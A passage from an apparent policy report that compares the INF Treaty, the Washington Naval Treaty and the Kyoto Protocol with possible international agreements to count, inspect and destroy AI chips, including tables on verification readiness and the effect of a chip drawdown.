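| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | Modern, mobile, three warheads each |
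| SS-23 | Soviet Union | 239 | Newly deployed |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet Union | 155 | Old types that the SS-20 was replacing |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 80 | Tested, never deployed |

The treaty's own data, current on 1 November 1987, differ slightly, listing 859 American and 1,752 Soviet missiles, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). The governments updated the figures to 846 and 1,846 when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, according to the official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019). Most of the Soviet increase probably comes from the 80 SSC-X-4s, which the 1987 totals seem to leave out because the Soviet Union had never deployed them.

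The totals understate the Soviet loss in warheads, since the SS-20s alone could carry 1,962 and each American missile carried one. But they overstate what both sides gave up, because a fifth of the American missiles were already in storage and the Soviet Union had been retiring its SS-4s and SS-5s for a decade.

### Why Moscow accepted the larger loss

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 missile in the mid-1970s. In response, NATO decided in 1979 to deploy 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing IIs in Western Europe, starting in 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides eliminate these missiles. None of the new American missiles had arrived, so he was asking Moscow to scrap hundreds of existing missiles in exchange for the cancellation of planned ones, and Moscow refused. By November 1987 the United States had deployed 429, so the same proposal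 now required both sides to give up deployed missiles.

Gorbachev later called the SS-20 deployment a mistake because it had let the United States put Pershing IIs five minutes' flight from Moscow. "This was like holding a gun to our head," he told The Moscow Times (2012). He was defending his own treaty, but declassified documents from the time, published by the National Security Archive (2019), support his account. They show that the Soviet military backed the treaty because it saw the Pershing IIs as the most threatening missiles, although many officers objected to giving up shorter-range ones.

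Gorbachev had other motives too. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that a scandal had weakened Reagan, that only a major Soviet initiative would produce an agreement before Reagan left office, and that the concessions would not harm Soviet security. Gorbachev hoped the treaty would lead quickly to a halving of long-range arsenals, and he conceded a good deal in that hope. The Soviet side maintained that the SS-23 could fly only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit, but gave up all 239. In July Gorbachev told the Politburo that even disproportionate cuts were justified if they cleared Europe of nuclear weapons.

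The Soviet Union could accept unequal cuts because they would remove a threat to it and leave both sides with the same number of missiles. It had earlier insisted on counting British and French missiles but dropped the demand. A leading AI state might likewise accept a larger cut to remove a rival's capability that it fears. Barbados poses no such threat, so it has nothing comparable to trade. Whether arms control needs rough parity is a separate question.

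### How each side checked the other

Each government first declared every missile and launcher by site, with map coordinates, site diagrams, photographs and the dimensions of each type, and then updated the list every six months. In June 1988 the United States declared 31 sites and the Soviet Union 130.

Baseline inspections, which checked the lists against what was actually at the sites, ran from 1 July to 29 August 1988 and covered all 161 sites. A team of up to ten flew in and waited at least four hours before naming the site it would inspect. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. The inspection protocol, available on the Federation of American Scientists website, gave the team 24 hours on site and allowed it to look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile. Inspectors could measure and weigh items, but only their hosts could operate the cameras.

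The two sides destroyed their missiles at designated sites, within 18 months for the shorter-range missiles and three years for the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) lists the permitted methods type by type. Crews burned or blew up rocket stages and crushed what remained. They sawed cruise missiles in two lengthwise and cut launch mechanisms apart at places "that are not assembly joints", so that nobody could bolt them together again. They also cut at least 78 centimetres off the back of each SS-20 launcher's chassis, but most of the truck remained. During the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, provided it collected no test data.

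Immediately before each destruction, an inspector from the other side confirmed the type and number of missiles. Afterwards, the inspection team's leader and a representative of the host country confirmed the result in writing. Harahan counts 129 American teams that watched Soviet eliminations between 1988 and 1991. Some disagreements concerned small physical details. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors found cruise missile canisters 20 inches shorter than those in the official photographs and wondered whether the Americans had an undeclared model. American officers explained the difference, and the Soviet team recorded it in the report without alleging a breach.

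To close a base, a government had to remove the missiles, demolish the support structures and stop all related activity. The other side then had 60 days to inspect it. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits over 13 years to check that nothing had returned.

Inspectors also monitored missile factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and went on assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked much the same, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant. They could not enter it, but they weighed, measured and scanned the large rail cars that came out, and could look inside eight missile canisters a year. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a former Pershing plant in Magna, Utah. Monitoring at the factory gates could last up to 13 years.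 All inspections ended on 31 May 2001, by which time the Americans had carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors 540.

### What survived, and how the treaty ended

Before a missile reached the destruction site, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear warhead and guidance system. The treaty did not limit how many warheads either country held. The factories, designs and engineers also remained.

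Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The right to inspect had expired in 2001, so neither government could settle the dispute with an inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), President Trump announced the American withdrawal in October 2018, citing Russian violations, and gave notice on 2 February 2019. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August. Trump had also complained that China, which was never a party, was free to build the same missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile of the kind it had banned.

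The missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty stayed destroyed, but the ban on building more lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. A leading state that still has its factories and designs can reverse a ban on new production more easily than any other part of the bargain.

### Declaring and counting chips

A treaty has to define AI chips before anyone can count them. The INF negotiators faced the same problem with dismantled ballistic missiles, and decided to count the longest stage as a whole missile. A chip treaty could likewise count the main processor as a chip, whether or not it was mounted on a board. The INF Treaty also treated every missile of a tested type alike. A parallel rule for chips would rate each model by what its hardware can do, so that sellers could not avoid the count by slowing chips down with software.

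Chips also differ greatly in speed, which a simple count misses, so most proposals convert them into equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. It would also give states 120 days to draw up an inventory, require notice of transfers, and provide for supervised destruction with certificates. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI.

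Under their rule on unmonitored chips, finding a single chip could prove a violation, as finding a single SS-20 would have under the INF Treaty after 1991, when none were allowed. AI chips would remain legal, however, so finding one would prove nothing unless every legal chip were on a list and in a known place. A registry of serial numbers that tracked chips from factory to scrapyard would let inspectors treat any unlisted chip as a violation.

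Checking a declared stock is fairly easy. If one in a hundred of the listed chips is missing, broken or fake, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Inspectors would have to run the sampled chips, because a worthless chip can look just like a good one. Finding undeclared chips is harder. INF inspectors could visit only declared sites, and the two sides relied on satellites for the rest of the country, but missiles are easier to find than chips because they need launchers, bases and crews. A hundred thousand H100s draw up to 70 megawatts when running, enough for power records or heat images to reveal them, but chips stored in a warehouse draw no power and can't be found this way. The smuggling ring that US prosecutors broke up had moved perhaps 5,000 chips, at about 31,000 dollars each.

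### Destroying chips and watching the factories

Destroying the chips would be the easy part. Inspectors could read the serial numbers, test a sample, watch a machine shred the chips and sign a joint report, much as the INF teams did. The memory mounted beside each processor would also have to be destroyed, since a workshop could otherwise remove and reuse it. This would serve the same purpose as the INF requirement to cut equipment away from its joints.

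New chip production needs closer monitoring than missile production at Votkinsk did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and storage of components, and continuous monitoring of chip factories by inspectors and cameras, with staff interviews and inventory audits. The inspectors would go inside the factories, which the Americans at Votkinsk could not do. They might have to, because a plant can make phone processors and AI chips on the same lines, and weighing boxes at the gate would not show which chips were inside.

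The chip industry is concentrated enough to make this practical. Fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips with features finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. But the most important of them belong to TSMC in Taiwan, so a US–China agreement would depend on inspections in a place that Beijing claims and Washington does not formally recognise as a state. The INF Treaty also covered missiles in seven other countries, and both superpowers obtained their allies' consent to inspections, but the politics of Taiwan would be much harder.

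### What is ready in 2026 and what does not exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review published in April 2026, rated 20 of these tools on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published work, took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and did not test any of the mechanisms. The ratings therefore reflect what experts believe would work, not what has worked against a determined cheat.

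| Step | INF missiles | AI chips | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the stock | Lists by site and type | Registry of serial numbers | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Check the declaration | Teams at every site | Inspectors in data centres | Deployable now |
| Find hidden stocks | Satellites | Power records, heat images, trade data | Coarse detection possible now |
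| Track what remains | Short-notice visits | Location checks by signal timing | Near-term |
| Watch new production | Monitors at factory gates | Monitors in chip plants | New plants easy to spot now; full controls near-term |
| Check how remaining items are used | Unnecessary, as none remained | Meters on chips, proofs of what a training run did | Needs research; no working prototype of the meters |

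Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply, which gives the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

Meters that count a chip's operations and stop it at a limit are much further away. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years might pass before enough of the world's chips had them. Hardware off-switches and cryptographic proofs that a developer stayed below a threshold are also at the research stage. Power records can show that a large data centre is busy, but no published study measures how often they lead to weather modelling or other heavy computing being mistaken for AI training.

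Ansari concludes that the tools an international treaty needs most are the least mature. This is a serious problem for caps and pauses, which depend on knowing how the remaining chips are being used. For a drawdown, inspectors only have to count chips, watch them being shredded and track deliveries from the factory, none of which requires a new kind of chip. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who campaign for a pause, propose registries, chains of custody and limits on production. They concede that some of their mechanisms, especially those that modify the hardware, are not ready yet.

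### What 100,000 destroyed chips would change

Suppose a leading state has a million H100-equivalents and adds 500,000 a year, while a lagging state has 100,000 and adds 50,000 a year. On 1 January the leader shreds 100,000 chips in front of foreign inspectors. Replacing them would cost about 3.1 billion dollars at 2025 prices.

| What the leader does | Leader's chips after one year | Lagging state's chips | Ratio after one year | Ratio after three years |
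|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Destroys 100,000 and keeps buying | 1,400,000 | 150,000 | 9.3 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| Keeps everything and stops buying | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 6.7 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Destroys 100,000 and stops buying | 900,000 | 150,000 | 6 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |

If the leader keeps buying, it replaces the destroyed chips in 73 days, and after three years the gap is almost as large as it would have been without the destruction. In the last row, nearly all of the effect comes from stopping new purchases, and destruction adds a little. The INF Treaty also combined destruction with a halt, since Article VI banned production and flight tests from the day the treaty took effect. Without that ban, the two sides could have replaced the missiles they destroyed in Texas and Kazakhstan with newer ones.

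The immediate effect on training is small too. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 11.6 days on a million chips and 12.9 days on 900,000. Destroying 100,000 chips, worth billions of dollars, would therefore delay the leader's run by a little over a day.

A drawdown reduces the leader's capacity even less if it destroys old chips. An H100 does roughly three times as many operations a second as its predecessor, the A100, so a leader that shreds 100,000 A100s loses about 33,000 H100-equivalents and replaces them in three and a half weeks. Governments also destroyed old weapons under the INF Treaty, including stored Pershing IAs and ageing SS-4s, but a missile remains dangerous for decades, while a chip can fall behind in a few years. A meaningful drawdown would have to be measured in H100-equivalents and include a fixed share of the newest chips.

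Unlike the SS-20, chips also have civilian uses. The processors that train a new model can also serve hospitals and schools, some of them in lagging states that rent computing time abroad. Those customers might reasonably ask why the leader is destroying the chips instead of giving them away. One answer is that giving them away would spread the capacity that the agreement was meant to limit. That answer will not satisfy a government that wants more of that capacity.

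Shredding a chip does not destroy the models already trained on it. A company can copy the weights to another data centre, much as Soviet and American crews removed the warheads before destroying the missiles. Engineers also keep their knowledge, and the remaining chips can do more over time because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. The comparison with warheads is limited, though, because running a model for millions of users takes many chips. A deep cut would still restrict how widely a leader could use the models it kept.

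### The six questions, for missiles and for chips

| Question | INF Treaty | A chip drawdown on the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The United States and the Soviet Union, later its successor states | The United States and China, with the consent of countries that host their chips or factories |
| From what baseline? | Everything held when the treaty took effect, down to zero | A declared stock in H100-equivalents, down to a number the two would have to bargain over |
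| By what date? | 18 months for shorter-range missiles, three years for the rest | Possibly within a year for the shredding, but the limit on new chips has to last |
| Who can check? | Each side checks the other, until 2001 | Each side checks the other, and outsiders only if the treaty admits them |
| What follows a default? | Talks in a joint commission, then withdrawal on six months' notice | Much the same, and a leader with money and suppliers can restock in months |
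| What do the others get? | Fewer missiles aimed at Europe and Asia | Nothing, unless the treaty gives them chips, access or a vote |

The fourth row matters most to a state that suspects the leaders of acting together. Soviet and American officers each wanted to catch the other side cheating, so the rest of the world could largely rely on their rivalry. But the five nuclear weapon states showed at the 2026 NPT conference that rivals can also cooperate against everyone else. Lagging states would therefore have reason to ask for inspectors of their own. The INF governments had military secrets to protect at their bases, but AI chips are commercial products with published specifications. If the owners removed the data drives first, inspectors from Kenya or Brazil could watch the chips being shredded without learning anything the owners needed to hide.

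## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: large cuts at fixed ratios

On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan give up nearly 1.9 million tons of capital ships, built and unfinished, and build no new ones for at least ten years. Few of the delegates had expected this. Capital ships were battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers, and governments used them to compare their strength, much as they later used warheads.

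Hughes proposed that each power keep a fixed tonnage of warships, with some powers allowed more than others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, sets no numerical limit on the leading states' arsenals, and the INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered.

| Country | To scrap or cancel (tons) | To keep (tons) | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 (15 unfinished ships, 15 old ones) | 500,650 | 63% |
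| Britain | 583,375 (4 planned ships, 19 old ones) | 604,450 | 49% |
| Japan | 448,928 (7 unfinished or planned ships, 10 old ones) | 299,700 | 60% |

The tonnages come from the proposal in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), with unfinished ships counted at their full size. The United States had already spent more than 330 million dollars on its fifteen unfinished ships, and some were over 60 per cent complete. The 49 per cent for Britain is generous, because Britain had already scrapped some of the old ships on its list. Japan would also drop eight ships, not included in the table, that it had planned but not started.

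### What the treaty fixed

Five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allows 525,000 tons of capital ships each to the United States and Britain, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7.

Hughes had proposed 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. The figures rose because of one ship, the Mutsu, which he had listed as unfinished. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, head of the Japanese delegation, replied that it had steamed 500 miles under its own power and was about to join the fleet. Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up an older battleship. In return, the United States finished two ships that were more than 90 per cent complete, and Britain was allowed to build two new ones, according to Naval Gazing (2018),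 a naval history blog.

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and no ship could be replaced until it was twenty years old. The building holiday ran until November 1931, with exceptions for two British ships and for France and Italy, whose fleets had aged during the war.

The three largest navies had to make their surplus ships unfit for war within six months of the treaty's entry into force in August 1923. Crews removed the guns, ammunition and aiming instruments, and either the side armour or the engines. Within eighteen months the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. Governments told one another the dates and dimensions of replacement ships, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors.

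France and Italy had no part in the early bargaining among the three largest navies. On 5 December the French ambassador asked for a French delegate to join the talks, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921). The French government feared that the three would agree on a principle that would count against France later. France ended up with a third of the British allowance.

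### Why the United States gave up the chance to outbuild everyone

The United States had the money and the shipyards to build the largest navy in the world. Hughes argued in public that each building programme led to another, and that the race would go on as long as anyone could afford it. If the other powers refused, President Harding proposed to tell them, "God damn you, it's a race!", according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The threat was believable because the American ships were already under construction. Harding also wanted an offer "sufficiently drastic" to prove his honesty to the American public and secure money from Congress if the talks failed.

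It is less clear that Congress would have paid to finish the ships. Taxpayers wanted relief after the war, and the historian John Ferris finds that the United States was unwilling to spend on sea power in the years that followed. In *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (2016), he concludes that it sacrificed more than any other country at Washington, and that both the American and British navies privately thought the treaty left Britain notably stronger at sea. So the United States gave up real ships and a lead that it might never have paid for. A lagging state judging such an offer needs to know what the leader would do without the agreement, and in 1921 nobody outside Washington could be sure.

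Besides saving money, the United States benefited when Britain and Japan ended their alliance, which Americans had feared might one day turn against them. The two countries instead joined a looser pact with the United States and France.

### Why Japan accepted 60 per cent

Japan's naval planners wanted 70 per cent of American strength. Officers on both sides thought the difference between 60 and 70 per cent might decide whether Japan could fend off the American fleet in a war. Kato still accepted Hughes's plan in principle at once, and said that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's (The Spectator, 1921).

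The argument was about how to measure existing strength. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*, a U.S. State Department telegram, Hughes wrote that the choice was between "competition in production or stopping where we are", and that existing strength gave a ratio nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6. He rejected any allowance based on national needs as a return to competitive building. But existing strength depended on whether unfinished ships counted, and the United States had by far the most of them. On the tonnages in Hughes's own proposal, Japan had 63 per cent of American strength in finished ships, or 68 per cent with the Mutsu, so Japanese officers could describe 70 per cent as roughly what they already had. If every unfinished ship counted at its full size, Japan had 56 per cent, so Hughes could describe 60 per cent as liberal.

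An American codebreaking bureau led by Herbert Yardley read the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegation the lowest ratio it could accept, and Hughes held out for that figure. Ferris doubts that the intercepts decided the outcome. Britain and the United States both wanted a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 and had strong positions, and the New York Times had guessed Japan's limit without the intercepts.

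Japan also had good reasons to settle. Ferris judges that Japan would have fallen much further behind in an open race. Kato saw that agreeing to limits on his own navy would also shrink the American one, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

Kato still had to win support at home for an inferior ratio, and in early December he asked Hughes and the chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour, to help him. According to minutes quoted in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record from 1936, he suggested a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific. The powers agreed. The United States could not strengthen its bases in Guam or the Philippines, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan accepted the same rule for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island groups. Singapore was exempt, as was Hawaii, which Kato had wanted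 to include.

This mattered at least as much as ten percentage points in the ratio. A fleet far from a dockyard cannot easily refuel or repair damage, so an American fleet fighting near Japan would have had to depend on Hawaii, thousands of miles away. A Japanese navy 60 per cent as large might well have been stronger there. One American critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), called the quarrel over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective.

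American officials never agreed on how much the United States had given up in making the concession. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, the diplomat Norman Davis said the United States had agreed to "surrender our position of superiority in the Pacific" for a pledge of political stability. Admiral William Standley pointed out that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them.

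### A smaller gap and the same order

A ratio sets each country's allowance as a fixed multiple of the others'. This makes deep cuts easier to negotiate, because all the countries can cut together without reopening the question of who is ahead, but it also makes the existing ranking a rule.

Hughes's plan cut the gap between the American and Japanese fleets by two-thirds, from about 598,000 tons to 201,000. The ratio of Japanese to American tonnage rose only from 56 to 60 per cent, even with unfinished ships counted in full. Ferris writes that Japan scrapped far less than Britain or the United States in both absolute and relative terms. The proposal's figures support him on absolute cuts, but Japan gave up a larger share of its fleet than Britain did.

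Japan had been behind before 1922 too, but it could have tried to catch up. Now it could do so only by breaking or ending the treaty. Parties could amend the terms by mutual agreement, which gave the two leaders a veto over any change in the ratio, and no provision let a country earn a larger share. (A similar ratio for AI chips would raise the same difficulty.)

### Competition moved to cruisers

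Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships. The United States and Britain would each have been allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan 60 per cent of those amounts. The treaty left these limits out. France accepted its low allowance of capital ships only on condition that the ratio did not extend to smaller vessels, and Britain would not limit its anti-submarine ships while France could build submarines freely.

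The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Navies then designed cruisers to the maximum. There were no inspectors, so each country declared its own ships' tonnage, and Japan and Italy both built heavy cruisers over the limit. Britain and Japan built many cruisers in the 1920s and the United States built few, so by Ferris's estimate the real ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan shifted from 5-5-3 to nearly 5-4-3.

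The treaty capped aircraft carriers at 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, but it let each country convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan turned the Akagi and the Kaga, both on Hughes's list, into carriers, and both launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in 1941. The political scientist Hedley Bull later warned American and Soviet negotiators that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines, and that limits on long-range missiles could have a similar effect.

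Closing the gap took two more conferences. At Geneva in 1927 Britain offered to extend the 5-5-3 ratio to every class of ship, but at a higher tonnage than Congress would fund. The Americans wanted Britain to accept a lower tonnage, Japan asked for a 70 per cent ratio, and the conference collapsed. In London in 1930 the three countries agreed on 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, and put off replacing battleships until 1936. The American allowance was well above what the United States had built, so it could build more cruisers while Britain had to cut.

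### Resentment of the ratio and Japan's exit

Opposition inside the Japanese navy had grown since 1922, especially on the Naval General Staff, which planned for war and distrusted the Navy Ministry's policy of limitation. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace this dispute up to a violent clash over the London treaty. The navy also argued its case in public, first through friendly journalists and from 1933 directly, according to *Return to great power competition*, a study of its publicity.

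By then many Japanese took the ratio as an insult. In November 1934 the ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told an American negotiator that the hostility began with the US Immigration Act of 1924, which shut out Japanese immigrants. He said his countrymen saw the act as an attempt to brand them an inferior race, and saw the same judgement in the "inferior naval ratio" (quoted in Oh 2025). The ratio was the same as in 1922, but a law on another subject had changed what people took it to mean.

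On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the treaty. In the covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Japan's basic policy was to end the ratio system and that it had asked the other powers to give notice jointly. None had agreed. Japan wanted a "common upper limit" for all navies, and the ambassador said it would discard half its fleet to get one, according to *Naval Treaty Denounced*, a press report from the time.

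That offer suggests that Tokyo cared more about rank than tonnage. It was also shrewd, because Japan's navy had one ocean to defend, while the American navy had two and the British navy had an empire, so equal fleets would have made Japan dominant in the western Pacific. The United States replied, in Hull's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934), that nations were entitled to equal security, which did not mean equal armaments. The argument had merit, but it came from a country with one of the two largest allowances, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

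### Did the ratio end the treaty?

Historians' verdicts have changed over time. Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), describes how commentators in the 1920s admired Hughes's boldness and those of the 1930s called it wishful thinking. Later historians put more weight on domestic politics. May's own explanation is largely that the settlements of the 1920s all depended on the American economy and fell apart in the Depression. Goldstein and Maurer point to Japan's actions in Manchuria, which it invaded in 1931, as proof that the wider Pacific agreements were flimsy.

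Others look for explanations inside Japan. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, seeks to explain why the government adopted the navy's risky demands by looking at institutions and civil-military relations. Matsudaira's remarks support status as an explanation.

The London treaty of 1930 is the best evidence against blaming the ratio alone. Japan's civilian leaders accepted unequal limits again, eight years after Washington, and told their delegates that they would make the admirals comply. The ratio was tolerable while those civilians were in control, but once they lost ground to the military, opponents of limitation had a grievance that the public could easily understand. A better ratio in 1922 might not have helped much, since by 1934 Japan wanted parity and would no longer have been satisfied with a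 70 per cent ratio.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Finke (2026), treats the naval treaty as a precedent for limits on computing power, because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built. The treaty is also a precedent for a leading state cutting its own forces. American, British and Japanese crews destroyed serviceable ships, and the United States, which had the most to lose, gave up the most. But the treaty also made the leaders' higher rank law, and the cuts did not make that inequality easier to defend in Tokyo twelve years later.

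### The six questions

| Question | Washington Naval Treaty |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The five main naval powers; only the largest three had to scrap ships at once |
| From what baseline? | Strength in November 1921, with unfinished ships counted |
| By what date? | Ships unfit for war within 6 months of entry into force, destroyed within 18 |
| Who can check? | No inspectors; governments reported on replacement ships and watched one another |
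| What follows a default? | No set penalty; any party could end the treaty for all with two years' notice, from the end of 1934 |
| What do the others get? | Lower costs for the five and a freeze on Pacific bases; nothing for countries outside |

Countries outside the treaty lost some of their access to foreign warships. Brazil, Argentina and Chile had all bought battleships from British or American yards before the First World War. The treaty forbade its parties to sell or give a warship to any foreign navy, and their yards could not build an outsider anything larger than the parties allowed themselves. Hughes had limited the naval talks to the powers that "control in the main the armament of the world", so a country without large shipyards had no say when the parties sank ships it might have bought second-hand. States that buy their chips abroad could face similar terms under limits on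 AI.

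## The Kyoto Protocol: binding limits for rich countries only

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries accepted numerical limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, with deadlines and outside review, while poorer countries accepted none. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, places its firm limits on the states without nuclear weapons. Of the four historical cases, Kyoto comes closest to a limit that binds only the leaders.

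### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. Under its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", every country has a duty to protect the climate, but those that did most to cause the problem, and can best afford to deal with it, should do more. In *The Kyoto Protocol*, the convention's secretariat bases the heavier burden on developed countries' responsibility for most of the greenhouse gases now in the atmosphere. Some of the carbon dioxide emitted before 1950 is still in the air, and an older introduction, *Kyoto Protocol*, mentions more than 150 years of industrial activity.

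The convention lists the countries with heavier duties in its Annex I. They are the 1992 members of the OECD, a group of wealthy economies, and the former communist countries of Europe ("economies in transition"). The convention committed them to adopting climate policies and reporting on them but set no binding limits on their emissions. In Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate numerical limits for Annex I countries and to add no new commitments for other countries.

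They finished in Kyoto in December 1997. Annex B of the protocol gives 38 countries a target, as a percentage of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Taken together, the targets required average emissions over 2008 to 2012 to be about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. The United Nations (1998) printed the full list, which includes these:

| Party | Target (base year = 100) | What happened |
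|---|---|---|
| European Community | 92 | Met, after members divided the cut among themselves |
| United States | 93 | Never ratified |
| Japan | 94 | Emitted more at home and bought credits |
| Canada | 94 | Withdrew |
| Russia and Ukraine | 100 | Emitted far less, with a large surplus |
| Norway | 101 | Emitted slightly more at home and bought credits |
| Australia | 108 | Met with the help of rules on land use |
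| Iceland | 110 | Met by leaving out emissions from some large new plants |

The European Community's members shared out the 8 per cent cut according to their circumstances. Germany and Denmark agreed to cut by 21 per cent, while Spain could increase its emissions by 15 per cent.

Countries with targets could also meet them by buying spare allowances from one another or by earning credits for emission cuts they paid for in other countries. The Clean Development Mechanism covered cuts in countries without targets. It brought investment to those countries, mostly to China and India, and a levy on its credits helped finance an Adaptation Fund for poorer countries.

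### The American refusal and the Canadian withdrawal

Five months before Kyoto, on 25 July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators declared that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless the agreement also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. Nor should it sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

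The senators objected that the exemption was "environmentally flawed". Emissions in developing countries were rising quickly, and the senators expected them to pass those of the United States and other OECD countries as early as 2015. They also feared that unequal treatment would harm American jobs and trade.

The resolution did not demand equal cuts, and a scheduled limit on the growth of Chinese emissions would have met its first condition. But the second condition was so vague that a senator who disliked any limit could say that a treaty failed it. That may explain how 95 senators could agree, including John Kerry, who later helped to negotiate the Paris Agreement. The resolution was non-binding, as noted in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997), but it was a clear warning because ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate. President Clinton's government signed the protocol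 in 1998 and never submitted it to the Senate.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001), he told four senators that he opposed it because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. He cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote as proof of a consensus against the protocol.

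Bush gave the exemption as his first reason, but most of the letter is about coal, electricity prices and power shortages in California. He also refused to impose mandatory carbon dioxide limits on American power plants, a domestic decision that did not depend on what China or India did. If China had committed to limits at Kyoto, Bush would have lost his best argument but might still have rejected the protocol.

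The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian campaign group, called his statement "retrogressive" in *Look who's talking!* and described the two countries' contribution to emissions as insignificant. The description was hard to defend for China, already the second-largest emitter. The argument was stronger per person, since the average American emitted about twenty times as much carbon dioxide as the average Indian. Byrd and Hagel were concerned about where emissions would grow, while the Indian campaigners were concerned about who had already used their share.

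The American refusal nearly stopped the protocol from taking effect. The protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for about 17, so once the United States had refused, Russia could block the treaty alone. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

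Canada had ratified the protocol but did little to cut its emissions, which rose well above its target. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave. He said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign credits, and that the protocol could not work because it did not cover the United States and China. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the period its target covered.

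Japan and Russia then declined to take targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The remaining countries promised to cut emissions by at least 18 per cent from 1990 levels. But the amendment that set these targets took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period, because too few governments had accepted it sooner. According to AirClim (2024), a Swedish environmental group, the results were still good, mainly because the European Union and the United Kingdom far exceeded their targets.

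### Why nearly everyone complied

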